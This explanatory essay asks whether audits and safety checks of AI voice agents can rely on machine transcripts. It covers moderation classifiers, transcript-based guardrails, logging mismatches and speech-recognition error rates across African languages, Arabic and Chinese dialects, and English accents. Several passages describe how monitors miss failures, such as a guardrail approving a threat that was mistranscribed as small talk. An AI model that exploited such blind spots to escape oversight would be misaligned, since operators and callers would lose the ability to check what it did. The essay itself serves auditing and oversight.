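# Can oversight of voice agents rely on machine transcripts in low-resource languages?

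## Voice agents, machine transcripts and the checks built on them

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation with a person and may act on it, for example by booking a table, giving advice or changing an account. Businesses already use voice agents on ordinary phone lines. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the review site Yelp uses one to take reservations and food orders, and another customer quoted there uses one for patients' calls, from booking an appointment to navigating care. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that figure includes dictation, which involves no agent.

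Whoever checks what voice agents tell people mostly works from text. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. A recogniser is one particular ASR system, and a machine transcript is the text it produces, uncorrected by a person. The transcript is usually close to what the caller said if they speak clear American English on a good line, but it may be far off if they speak isiZulu or switch between isiZulu and English. A call that went badly can then look fine in the transcript.

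### Two ways to build a voice agent

In a cascaded system, a recogniser transcribes what the caller said, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, and OpenAI now says that it was slow to respond and could lose information between the models. The design has one advantage for oversight, which is that the language model receives only the text, so a stored copy shows what the model received, including the recogniser's mistakes. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, suggests this design, which it calls "chained", to anyone who wants to store the transcript, run policy checks before the model responds, and generate speech only for an approved answer.

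In a speech-to-speech system, a model takes in audio directly and produces audio. Examples include ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and Amazon's Nova Sonic. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes harder work to a text model in the background. Speech-to-speech conversations can run without any transcript of the caller. If there is a transcript, it may come from a separate recogniser running alongside the model. In the reference pages for its Realtime API, through which developers use speech-to-speech models, OpenAI warns that the transcript may diverge from the model's interpretation and is only "a rough guide".

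### Languages, dialects and callers who mix them

A low-resource language is one with little transcribed speech available for training and testing, however many people speak it. More South Africans speak isiZulu at home than any other language, yet it has a tiny fraction of the transcribed audio that English has. The shortage affects the test results developers publish as well as the data they train on. Amazon's 2025 technical report on Nova Sonic uses FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages, but gives scores only for English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, so an operator in Durban can't use them to judge how the system would perform on isiZulu calls.

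A dialect is a variety of a language with its own words, grammar and sounds, while an accent is a matter of pronunciation alone. A speaker of Indian English, for example, may ask to "prepone" an appointment, meaning to bring it forward, and a speech recogniser that was not trained on the word will write something else. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for an earlier model, describes a test that isolates accent fairly well. OpenAI turned written test questions into synthetic speech based on 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, so the pronunciation varied but the wording did not. The model did marginally worse than with OpenAI's standard voices, and the difference was not significant. This result is encouraging for English accents in clean audio, but it does not extend to poor phone lines or other languages, because the voices were all English and the card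 lists background noise and cross-talk among the things such tests may miss.

Code-switching means mixing languages within an utterance. A well-known example is the title of a 1980 paper by the linguist Shana Poplack, "Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish y termino en español". It happens daily in call centres. In *AI voice is no longer the question. Choosing the right provider is*, von Maltitz (2026) writes that real customers "change languages halfway through a sentence" and gives this as one reason why production is harder than a demonstration. He runs 1Stream, a South African firm that sells such technology, so he has an interest in making foreign products look naive, but the observation is hardly controversial. Mazodze (2026), in *Lost in translation*, reports that researchers as well as local vendors warn that imported voice agents misread South African accents and languages.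 *Speech-to-Speech (Amazon Nova 2 Sonic)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists automatic language detection and switching as a feature. Listing a feature doesn't show how well it works, though, and even if the model follows a caller who switches languages, a separate recogniser used alongside it may not.

### Who checks the calls, and why they read

A monitor is any automatic check that reads or listens to conversations and flags some of them. Live monitors do this during the call, and may also block a reply or end the call. The company's quality teams review finished calls to score the agent and find what needs fixing. Outside auditors and regulators come later, and want to know how often something goes wrong and for whom. Complaint investigators want to know what each side said in one particular call. Auditors and investigators depend on whatever the operator chose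 to keep.

All of them have good reasons to prefer text. A reviewer can search a year of transcripts for "refund" in seconds. Most people read faster than others talk, and they can skim. Text also takes less storage. A minute of talk at 150 words comes to roughly 900 bytes of English text, while a minute of uncompressed audio takes about 2.9 megabytes at 24,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a common format for these systems. Compression and telephone-quality sound make the audio much smaller, but it still takes more space than the text.

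The main reason for using transcripts is probably that the tools already exist. Developers have spent years building text classifiers that flag threats, sexual content or advice on self-harm, and transcripts let them apply the same classifiers to speech.

### What developers state about their own checks

According to the 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI ran its "existing moderation classifier" over text transcriptions of both the user's speech and the model's, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. For erotic and violent speech, the classifier ran on a transcription of the user's request. In testing, OpenAI also scored only the text of the model's answers, except where the sound itself was at issue. The card's finding that the model refuses forbidden requests about as reliably in speech as in writing (0.93 of audio answers were "not unsafe", against 0.95 in text) therefore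 rests on transcripts. The exception was voice cloning, for which OpenAI built a separate classifier that checked the audio, because a transcript doesn't show whose voice the model is using.

Developers who build on these models get similar tools. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the manual for one of its software kits, describes guardrails, which are rules that can cut the agent off in mid-sentence. They "run against the transcript stream of the agent's response", by default every 100 characters and once more at the end. Generating the transcript usually takes less time than speaking it, so a text check can often stop a bad answer before the caller hears it. The manual's sample guardrail looks for one name, "Dom", in the transcript, so it depends on the transcript spelling that name correctly.

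Those guardrails check the agent's half of the conversation. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents a way to check the caller's half. LiteLLM is a program that sits between an application and the models it uses. In an ordinary Realtime session, the model may start to answer before the transcript of the caller's last sentence has arrived. LiteLLM therefore switches off automatic replies, waits for the transcript, runs the guardrail on it, and then either lets the model respond or plays a spoken warning. The guardrail checks only the transcript, not the audio, so if the recogniser mistranscribes a threat as small talk, the guardrail will approve it.

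The evidence on OpenAI's newer consumer product is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, and can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement infrastructure for its text models, which suggests that the checks use transcripts, but the card does not specify whether the live checks read text or process audio. For one safety evaluation, OpenAI transcribed recordings that users had agreed to share, generated the model's response and then judged that response. Amazon's report on Nova Sonic mentions "input and output moderation" but also does not specify whether it works on text or audio.

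Reliance on transcripts is easiest to document in quality teams. In March 2024, AWS announced that managers using Amazon Connect, its contact-centre software, could automate the evaluation of up to 100% of customer interactions. In 2026 it added generative AI grading of calls handled by an AI agent (*Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions*). A manager writes a criterion in plain language, such as "Were all of the customer issues resolved by the AI agent?", and the software returns an assessment with its reasoning and the relevant points in the conversation transcript. AWS's *Performance evaluations of self-service interactions in Amazon Connect* suggests using these evaluations to detect an AI agent that repeatedly fails to understand the customer. This can be hard to detect from a machine transcript, because the speech recogniser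 may also have transcribed the customer's words wrongly.

People can still listen to calls when using any of these products. AWS's *Evaluate contact center agent performance in Amazon Connect* tells human evaluators to review the audio, the transcript or both. OpenAI advises developers to complement automated scores with human listening, to test recognition across accents, language switches, names and numbers, and, for a booking assistant, to check that the system saved the correct appointment. But people can listen to only a limited number of calls, while an automated grader can read the transcript of every call, so most checking will rely on transcripts.

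### Scoring a transcript

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). It compares the machine transcript with a reference transcript, which people have made or checked:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. Since insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. If a caller answers "no" and the recogniser writes "oh I know", there are one substitution and two insertions for a single reference word, so WER is 300%. The character error rate (CER) is the same fraction with letters in place of words. It is helpful for languages that express a lot of meaning in one word. In isiZulu, *angihambi* means "I am not going", and one wrong letter in it counts as a full word error in WER.

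Now take an instruction about medicine. The speaker says:

"Do not take the second tablet"

and the recogniser writes:

"do now take the second tablet"

Scorers normally ignore capitals, so this counts as one substitution in six words, with S = 1, D = 0, I = 0 and N = 6, and the WER is 1/6 = 16.7%. The CER is lower, at 3.4%, because only one of the sentence's 29 characters, including spaces, is wrong. But the error removes the prohibition, so the transcript reads like an instruction to take the tablet.

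If "Our neighbour organised the theatre trip" is transcribed as "our neighbor organized the theater trip", three of the six words differ, so the WER is 50%. Four character edits in 40 give a CER of 10%. Nobody would misunderstand this transcript, but both measures rate it about three times worse than the dangerous one, because they count differences without weighing how each affects the meaning. The problem is worse in languages without a standard spelling, where a recogniser can get a high WER for perfectly readable text.

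WER is still useful because it is easy to compute once a reference transcript exists, it allows comparisons between recognisers on the same recordings, and a very high figure is a fair warning that something is wrong. But it does not measure whether the recogniser got the important words right.

### Three questions in one

Whether oversight can rely on machine transcripts depends on what the overseer wants from them, and the title question comes apart into three.

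Transcription errors can hide some of a voice agent's failures. Suppose a caller tells a pharmacy's voice agent that the doctor said "do not take the second tablet", and the agent suggests taking it with food. If the transcript has "now" instead of "not", the advice looks sound, and a grader given only the text will pass it. Other failures are still visible in a poor transcript. If a caller makes the same request four times, the repetition shows even when half the words are wrong.

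To count failures from transcripts, an overseer has to know how many the check missed. Suppose English and isiZulu callers each make 1,000 calls, and 50 in each group go wrong. If the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) is 90% in English and 50% in isiZulu, it flags 45 English calls and 25 isiZulu ones, leaving aside false alarms. An auditor who treats the flags as a full count will wrongly report that isiZulu callers get better service.

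A transcript alone cannot prove what was said in a particular call. A recogniser with a word error rate of 5% over thousands of calls may still have written "now" for "not" in the call that somebody is complaining about, and a plain transcript does not mark the word as doubtful. The investigator needs the recording, or some other trace of the call that does not come from the recogniser.

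## Finding out which transcript is in the log

A call log usually alternates between lines for the caller and lines for the agent, but these lines may not match what each side said. Every exchange involves four things that can differ: the caller's words, the text a speech recogniser produced from them, the input the model acted on, and the reply as the caller heard it. Depending on the product, the model may never have received the text on the caller's line, and the agent's line may contain words that nobody heard.

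In a hybrid of the cascaded and speech-to-speech designs, the model takes in audio directly but writes its reply as text, which a separate synthesiser reads aloud. The table shows what coincides in each design.

| Design | Do the caller's words match the recogniser's text? | Did the model act on the recogniser's text? | Does the agent's logged line match what the caller heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
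| Cascaded | Only if the recogniser was right | Yes | Only if the synthesiser read the text correctly and the caller let it finish |
| Hybrid | Only if the recogniser was right | No, it acted on the audio | As for cascaded |
| Speech-to-speech | Only if the recogniser was right | No, it acted on the audio | Only if the transcript of the model's speech is right and the caller let it finish |

### What a mishearing leaves behind

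Suppose a caller asks a clinic's cascaded agent to cancel Friday's appointment, but the recogniser transcribes "cancel" as "confirm". The language model then confirms the appointment and tells the caller so. The log contains a request to confirm, a matching action and a polite reply, so it looks consistent to both a monitor and a human reader, even though the caller asked to cancel.

In a speech-to-speech system, the same kind of slip makes the agent look worse in the log than it was on the call. In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Sathurshanath described telling an agent "My wifi doesn't work". The transcript had "My wife isn't well", but the agent answered correctly about the wifi. A reviewer with only the text would conclude that the agent had gone off topic.

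A correct transcript can also hide a mistake by the model. Suppose a caller asks to transfer fifteen dollars and the recogniser correctly writes "fifteen", but the model interprets it as fifty and replies "Done". The mistake is visible only in the tool call, the structured command that the model sends to other software, because that contains the amount the model acted on. Another developer in the Gemini thread found that spoken Chinese could appear as Japanese or Korean in the transcript, yet the Chinese was correct when the developer had the model pass the caller's speech to a tool.

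Forum posts like these prove that something can happen, but not how often. People rarely post to report that their transcript was fine.

### What providers state about the caller's line

OpenAI's *Realtime* reference warns that the transcript of the caller's lines is only a "rough guide", because a separate recogniser produces it. The recogniser runs asynchronously, so a log that lists events in order of arrival can put a question below its answer. Developers can avoid this by sorting on the identifiers that OpenAI attaches to each turn.

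Transcription can also fail, and OpenAI's server then sends a separate failure message. If the operator doesn't store those messages, a blank caller line may mean that the caller was silent, that the recogniser failed, or that transcription was off. A transcript can also stop partway. A post on Google's forum, *Live API Input Transcription Stops After ~100 Chunks Despite Audio Processing Continuing*, describes a transcript that stopped about ten seconds into a long turn, although the model still used everything the speaker said.

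Google's *Live API* reference describes the input transcription as sent independently of other messages, with no guaranteed order, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* calls it "independent of the model turn". Both statements concern timing, and neither includes OpenAI's warning that the text may differ from what the model understood. The wifi example suggests that it can.

Ultravox sells a voice model that takes in audio and, according to the company's *FAQ*, "never sees text transcripts". By default, a traditional recogniser produces the transcripts, solely to help people see quickly what is happening in their calls. When the transcript and the reply disagree, Ultravox considers a wrong transcript the most common cause and suggests listening to the recording. Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice agents, includes a similar warning about Ultravox in its code.

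Read literally, Amazon's documentation implies instead that the logged text records what the model acted on, even though Nova Sonic is a speech-to-speech system. AWS's *Handling output events with the bidirectional API*, the guide for the first version of Nova Sonic, says that the caller's transcript arrives before the reply and delivers "the model's understanding of the user's speech". But this is one phrase in a guide to message formats, and it doesn't explain how the text relates to the model's processing of the audio. An auditor should get a clearer answer from Amazon before relying on this description.

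The transcript also depends on the settings. Google's default mode is verbatim, but its "SMART" mode removes filler words, repetitions and false starts, tidies the grammar and applies speakers' self-corrections. If a caller says "send fifty, no, fifteen", the SMART transcript may have only "send fifteen", and a reviewer will struggle to see why the agent sent fifty. Word timestamps don't work in SMART mode, so a transcript that has them was probably made in verbatim mode.

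Even the operator may not know which recogniser produced a line in the log. In *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a post on the forum of the voice-agent platform LiveKit, Royi asked for help with an agent that used an OpenAI speech-to-speech model. The agent seemed to understand Hebrew, but parts of the log were gibberish. LiveKit's support explained that the platform can send the caller's audio to the model and to a separate recogniser at the same time. Royi added a separate recogniser from Deepgram, but the log was still bad because LiveKit's dashboard was still displaying the transcript from OpenAI's side. When Royi switched that transcript off, the caller's lines on the dashboard went blank, and Deepgram's text arrived correctly through another channel. Anyone who had used the dashboard to judge Deepgram's Hebrew would have been judging OpenAI's transcript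 instead.

According to a copy of OpenAI's developer notes hosted by Glama, the service drops some audio from the model's working memory when a transcript is available, to save space. If that includes the caller's audio, the model may have to rely on the transcript for earlier parts of a long call. A transcription error that did no harm when the caller spoke could then affect a reply ten minutes later.

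### Asking the model for its own transcript

If the recogniser and the model can disagree, one remedy is to have the model transcribe the audio itself. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) shows developers how to do this. After the caller finishes a turn, the application sends the model a second request over the same connection. The request specifies text-only output, includes instructions to transcribe word for word, and uses a setting that keeps the result out of the live conversation.

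OpenAI's example is an insurance call in which the separate recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the agent correctly replied about an auto accident. Using one model to both transcribe and reply should reduce such mismatches. The model can also draw on the rest of the call, so it is more likely to spell a name correctly if the caller has given it several times. In OpenAI's examples, transcribing this way cost three to five times as much as ordinary transcription when the model received only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it received the whole conversation.

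A limit of this method is that the second transcript may not show what the model understood the first time. OpenAI describes it as "a new inference pass", in which the model processes the audio again under different instructions. In the example of the caller who asked to transfer fifteen dollars, the model may write "fifteen" on the second pass, which leaves the transfer of fifty unexplained. Or it may repeat its mistake and write "fifty", making the log consistent but wrong, as in a cascaded system. Giving the model the whole conversation could make a repeated mistake more likely, for instance if the caller had mentioned fifty dollars earlier. OpenAI's sample instructions forbid the model to fix grammar, guess at spellings or translate when the caller switches languages, but the model may not follow them.

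The model's own transcript is probably better for working out why the agent replied as it did, but a separate recogniser's transcript is better for checking the agent, because the recogniser is more likely to make different mistakes from the model. If both handle the language badly, neither transcript may be much use.

### What the caller heard

The agent's side of the log can differ from what the caller heard, even in a cascaded or hybrid system, where the model writes the reply as text. The caller hears only the synthesised speech, so if the synthesiser misreads a booking code, the log can have the right code while the caller writes down the wrong one.

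The agent's line in the log may be a transcript of its speech rather than the text the model wrote. Harsh-harlequin, a user of Vapi, another platform for voice agents, reported such a case in *(Urgent) Vapi is passing Agent transcription model causing numerous spelling errors*. According to the report, the model wrote an email address beginning "triston", the agent read it aloud, and a recogniser transcribed the speech as "tristin". Vapi then sent the misspelt version back to the model as part of the conversation history.

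In a speech-to-speech system, the log needs a transcript of the model's speech. Google describes its version as part of the server's generated output, so it should match the model's speech more closely than the caller's transcript matches the caller's, though gaps are still possible. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a model that kept speaking after its transcript stopped mid-sentence, and asks which of the two counts as the real answer. For oversight, the audio has to count, since that is what reached the caller.

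Interruptions cause a more ordinary problem. Imagine that an agent starts to say "Your payment will go out today, unless your balance is too low", and the caller cuts in after "today". The full text contains a warning the caller never heard. These systems generate speech faster than they play it, so when the caller interrupts, there is often a stretch of finished audio still waiting. Providers handle it differently:

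- OpenAI lets the application report how much of the audio had played. The server then cuts the rest and deletes its text transcript of that message, so that no unheard text stays in the model's context. A log taken from the server's copy afterwards may therefore lack even the words the caller did hear, while one saved earlier may include words the caller didn't.
- Google Cloud keeps only what the server had already sent to the application. Since the application may not have played all of it, the history can still include unheard words.
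- Amazon's Nova Sonic produces a text marked "SPECULATIVE", which is what the model plans to say, and later a "FINAL" one, a sentence-level transcription of what it actually spoke. AWS's *Event flow sequence* lists both for the newer Nova 2 Sonic too. A log should keep the final text, or it may present plans as speech.
- ElevenLabs' *Client events* describes a correction message that contains both the original reply and the shortened one. For a reviewer this is the most convenient arrangement, provided the operator stores it.

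When a caller interrupts, Google's server cancels the agent's tool calls, but Google warns that some may already have had effects, which the application may try to undo. A booking may therefore exist even if the log shows the booking command as cancelled.

### EVA-Bench: scoring the words and the sound

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow (2026) had to sort out the same four things to compare 12 voice agents (seven cascaded, two hybrid and three speech-to-speech) in *EVA-Bench*. They built a simulated caller that talks to each agent over live audio. The 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare, and IT support, and each agent attempted every scenario five times. When the simulated caller made a mistake, automatic checks discarded the conversation and reran it. This happened in 12% of trials in four of the systems.

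The caller is a program, so the researchers know the text it was meant to speak, unlike a reviewer of real calls. They judged the agent's reasoning against that text in hybrid and speech-to-speech systems, but in cascaded systems they judged the language model against the transcript it received. A cascaded model that follows a wrong transcript therefore loses no marks for faithfulness. The error appears instead in the task completion score, which compares the final state of a database with the correct one. A company that grades its cascaded agents from transcripts alone has only the faithfulness score.

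The benchmark's measure for the reply is called speech fidelity. An audio-language model, which can answer questions about a recording, checks whether the agent's speech matches the intended text, especially for items such as codes, dates and amounts. Speech-to-speech systems have no intended text, so for them the model checks whether the agent correctly spoke the key items from the caller's turns and the tool results. Average scores ran from 0.913 to 0.996. Because the test differs between designs, the scores don't support ranking one design above another, but most speech was evidently accurate. The errors were mainly in codes and similar items, which callers can't check from context. The model's judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.777 against 0.754 on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement).

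The benchmark also tests the recognisers in the cascaded systems on key items in the caller's speech, such as names, dates and confirmation codes. Across the seven systems, accuracy on these items correlated with task completion at 0.93. Systems that got fewer than 70% of the items right completed 37% of tasks on average, while the others completed 60%.

That is a strong correlation, but it comes from only seven systems, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.99. The systems also differed in their language models. Two of them used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but completed 61% and 47% of tasks, so the recogniser can't explain all the variation in task completion. Bogavelli and colleagues call transcription a "candidate bottleneck", which seems about right. The practical lesson for an overseer is to score names, codes and amounts separately from the overall word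 error rate.

All the conversations were in English. The researchers tested one accent, French, with a different synthetic voice from the baseline, so the effect of the accent can't be separated from that of the voice. Task completion fell by an average of 10 percentage points in the cascaded systems, while no speech-to-speech system showed a significant loss of accuracy. With café noise added, the cascaded systems lost 19 points on average, and the speech-to-speech systems stayed within five. If this holds elsewhere, it is a problem for oversight, because the agents that cope best with accented callers are the ones whose logs are the least reliable record of what the model acted on. But it may not hold for isiZulu, since a model trained on little isiZulu may misunderstand the audio too.

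### Tracing each line to its source

Which transcript is in the log depends on how the operator has set up the product, and the documentation only describes what the product can do. A reviewer can usually find out by making a few test calls, recording them outside the product, and comparing the recordings with the log.

1. Ask the operator whether the model receives audio or text, which recogniser writes the caller's lines and with what settings, and what produces the agent's lines. The answers should cover the dates under review, because any of these may have changed since.
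2. Switch off caller transcription in a test copy and call again. If the agent still responds sensibly to what the caller says, the model is working from audio, and the caller's lines come from a recogniser on the side. If the operator won't allow this, find phrases that the transcript regularly gets wrong and see whether the replies follow the sound or the text.
3. Read out a script in the callers' own languages, with a name, a code and an amount corrected mid-sentence. Compare the recording with the caller's line and with any tool call. If the correction has disappeared from the text, something is tidying the transcript.
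4. Interrupt the agent halfway through a sentence, then look at whether the log has the whole sentence, only the part that played, or nothing.
5. Get the agent to read back an unusual name and a long code. If the log misspells a name that is correct in the model's own output, the agent's line is probably a transcription of its speech.
6. Write the source next to each field of the log, including the order in which the lines appear, and repeat the calls whenever the operator changes the model, the recogniser or the dashboard.

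## What published tests show about languages and dialects

Once a reviewer knows which recogniser transcribed the caller, published tests give a rough idea of how often it gets words wrong in the caller's language. In natural speech, the best recognisers now get about one word in ten wrong in Vietnamese, one in four in Malay and one in two in Moroccan Arabic. In African languages, the best downloadable models typically get a third of the words wrong, and most of the others get nearly all of them wrong. However, none of these tests used calls to a voice agent, and some of the headline figures are easy to misread.

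### Thirty-nine African languages

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a team at Microsoft's research lab in Nairobi, is one of the larger tests of speech recognition in African languages. The team ran 52 downloadable recognisers on 199,438 recordings in 39 languages, drawn from six public collections. According to the paper, just over half of the recordings are conversational, and most of the rest are sentences read aloud.

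The nine best models all belong to Omnilingual ASR, a family that Meta released in November 2025. The two most accurate have median WERs across the languages of 32% and 34%. Two models from MMS, an older Meta family, come next, each with a median of 52%. None of the other 41 models has a median below 96%. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a very common choice, has a median of 98%. Even the best model has a WER above 32% in about half of the languages.

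The paper also gives the median WER for each language family, pooled across all 52 models. By the team's count, 19 of those models learned only from English. The median is 99% for Niger-Congo, the family of isiZulu, Swahili and Yoruba, and 100% for Afroasiatic, which includes Arabic, Amharic and Hausa. Because of the pooling, these figures describe a middling model that nobody would choose to transcribe these languages. Arabic also has the highest pooled CER of all 39 languages, above 90%. Muchai and colleagues blame the complexity of the script, but much of the error may simply come from models that can only write Latin letters and so get every Arabic letter wrong. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), however, tested a different set of recognisers on Arabic sentences read aloud, and the best had a WER of 7%.

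PazaBench is most useful for ruling recognisers out. If Whisper wrote a log of calls in an African language, its median error of 98% is reason enough to check the text against some audio before anyone reads further. Omnilingual ASR's 34% does not show that it would do as well on isiZulu phone calls. The test did not cover commercial services or measure the effect of noise or of switching languages. The recordings are public, so developers may have trained on some of them, and the team advises treating the results as comparisons between models.

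An operator with a lot of calls may also choose to log them with a faster, less accurate model. On one high-end graphics processor, handling one recording at a time, the model with the 34% WER ran at 7.5 times the speed of speech, so it would take about 133 hours to transcribe 1,000 hours of calls. A faster model in the same family would take about eight hours, with a WER of 39%, and the smallest and fastest would take under two, with a WER of 54%.

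### Why error rates don't compare across languages

The model with a word error rate of 34% has a character error rate of only 9%, so most of its wrong words are probably close to right, with perhaps a quarter of their letters wrong. Long words, which are common in isiZulu, widen the gap between the two rates.

"I will see you tomorrow" is *ngizokubona kusasa* in isiZulu, where the first word contains "I", "will", "see" and "you". If the recogniser mistakes "you" for "them", the English transcript has one wrong word in five, a WER of 20%. The isiZulu transcript becomes *ngizobabona kusasa*, which has one wrong word in two, a WER of 50%, even though the mistake and its consequences are the same. CER is higher in English, with 4 wrong characters in 23 (17%), than in isiZulu, with 2 in 18 (11%).

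Word length alone can produce a gap like this. If a recogniser gets 4% of letters wrong at random, it will get about 15% of four-letter words and 28% of eight-letter words wrong. Real errors cluster, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always disadvantages the language with longer words.

The measure also varies. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so testers usually count characters. Tu and colleagues report CER for Chinese, Japanese and Korean but WER for Vietnamese, so their best results for Korean (9.9%) and Vietnamese (9.6%) aren't directly comparable. Results also depend on the test set, even within one language. Tu and colleagues' best CER for Japanese is 2.4% on one collection of read sentences and 18.8% on another. Spelling probably explains part of the gap, because a Japanese word can often be written correctly in either kanji or phonetic script, and the scorer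 may accept only one.

Error rates can safely be used to compare two recognisers tested on the same recordings with the same scoring rules. But an error rate of 50% for isiZulu and 20% for English doesn't show that isiZulu transcripts are two and a half times worse for a reviewer.

### Meta's 1,600 languages

Meta says Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had supported before. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnilingual ASR* that their largest model has a character error rate (CER) of 10% or less in 78% of the 1,570 languages they could sort into groups.

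Nobody else has come close to that coverage, but the pass mark is generous. In PazaBench, models from this same family with a median CER of 9% or 10% had a WER of about a third, so a model can pass Meta's test in a language while getting about one word in three wrong.

The success rate also depends heavily on the amount of training data. Where Meta had at least ten hours of transcribed speech, about 95% of languages passed. It had less for 546 languages, all of them low-resource. Of these, 195 (36%) passed, and the group's average CER was 18%.

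Accuracy also depends on the kind of speech. For more than 1,000 of the languages, Meta relied on a collection made up mainly of religious readings, on which the model's average CER is 1.9%. Meta also paid for new recordings of people speaking naturally, often with background noise. In the languages that only these recordings cover, the average CER was 22.6%. Those are different languages, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of speaking style. A comparison within 13 languages comes closer. Meta already had other recordings of these languages, but a model trained without the new natural speech had a CER of 39.5% on it, compared with 11.5% for a model trained with it. So a recogniser can be said to support a language because it does well on religious readings, and still transcribe a customer's phone call badly.

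### Reading aloud and talking

GigaSpeechBench, published in June 2026, compares how commercial speech recognisers perform on spontaneous and read speech. Tu and colleagues collected 690 hours of speech, mostly from YouTube, and paid an annotation company to transcribe it. They looked for spontaneous conversation and left out videos in which people mainly read from a script. For most of the material, they also preferred videos from the past year, because developers were less likely to have used them in training. They then ran many of the same recognisers on FLEURS, which consists of read sentences.

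The table gives WER in per cent. The best recogniser often differs between the two kinds of speech, so the last two columns show results for one product, Google's Chirp 3.

| Language | Best, read aloud | Best, spontaneous | Chirp 3, read aloud | Chirp 3, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Thai | 5.9 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 | 14.9 | 3.4 | 20.0 |
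| Filipino | 6.6 | 23.7 | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Malay | 3.9 | 25.2 | 3.9 | 29.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8 | 37.1 | 14.2 | 42.7 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 3.9% error rate for Malay, and a reviewer could still find more than a quarter of the words wrong. The recogniser that does best on read speech may also not be the best for spontaneous speech. A mid-sized Omnilingual model had the best result for Egyptian Arabic on FLEURS, which uses read speech, but got 52% of the words wrong in spontaneous speech.

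The Egyptian comparison overstates the effect of spontaneous speech, because FLEURS speakers read Modern Standard Arabic aloud, while Egyptians on YouTube mostly speak Egyptian Arabic. Phone calls may be harder or easier to transcribe than these videos, since the sound is poorer but usually only one person talks at a time and the subject is narrower.

Some of the team work at Alibaba, whose recognisers have the best score in 23 of the 26 languages, regions, dialects and accents in the test. The best scores might be slightly worse in an independent test, but the affiliation is no reason to doubt the error rates of the other products. Some of the competing products are also old by now, including Whisper large-v3, from 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, from early 2025.

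### Arabic and Chinese dialects

A recogniser whose product page lists "Arabic" may handle some Arabic speech well and barely handle the rest. In GigaSpeechBench, the lowest word error rate (WER) of any system tested is 13.8% for Syria, 16.6% for Saudi Arabia, 28.5% for Iraq, 37.1% for Egypt, 44.2% for Algeria and 51.3% for Morocco. Whisper large-v3 alone ranges from 19% for Syria to 92% for Morocco. The lowest WER for the United Arab Emirates, 26.3%, is suspicious because it comes from GPT-4o Transcribe, which scored between 32% and 71% for the other six countries, and the next-best system scored 35.2% for the Emirates.

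In *NADI 2026*, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which research teams tried to transcribe Arabic dialects better than unadapted Whisper large-v3.

- On speech from six countries, with no hint of the dialect, the best WER was 44.2%, against 57.9% for Whisper. The runner-up, at 44.7%, simply used an Arabic model from the company Cohere as it came.
- On recordings degraded to imitate a very bad connection, the best was 43.2%, against 81.4%. The organisers reduced the sound to 4,000 samples a second, half the rate of an ordinary phone line, so a normal call should be easier.
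- On Tunisian speech that keeps switching into French and English, the best was 14.4%, against 88.6%.

The Tunisian result is remarkable, especially for a six-week contest. The three best teams each adapted models to this kind of speech and combined several of them. The test included less than two hours of talks and podcasts, and a person giving a talk is probably easier to transcribe than an annoyed customer in a taxi. Still, cutting the error rate from 89% to 14% turns a useless transcript into one that a reviewer can follow. An overseer who finds that the standard recogniser fails in some dialect should ask about an adapted one before giving up on transcripts.

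Chinese dialects vary just as much. The best character error rate (CER) in GigaSpeechBench is 6.1% for Cantonese, 17.0% for Wu (the group that includes Shanghainese) and 43.2% for Gan. In some cases, the choice of recogniser matters more than the dialect. On Wu, CERs range from 17% to 86% across recognisers. The 27.7% CER for Min is harder to interpret because the reference transcripts are Mandarin translations, so a recogniser that accurately transcribed the Min words would be penalised.

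### English accents since 2020

In the best-known study of this kind, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five commercial recognisers in 2020 on English interviews with Black and white Americans, matched for age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers* reports that the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples (averaging 15 seconds) from Black speakers and under 2% of those from white speakers. This figure matters more to a reviewer than the average, because a reader can often work around scattered errors but can do little with a stretch in which half the words are wrong.

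Koenecke's team found an equally large gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not be the main cause. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites this and later research as evidence that the gap comes from how recognisers process sounds.

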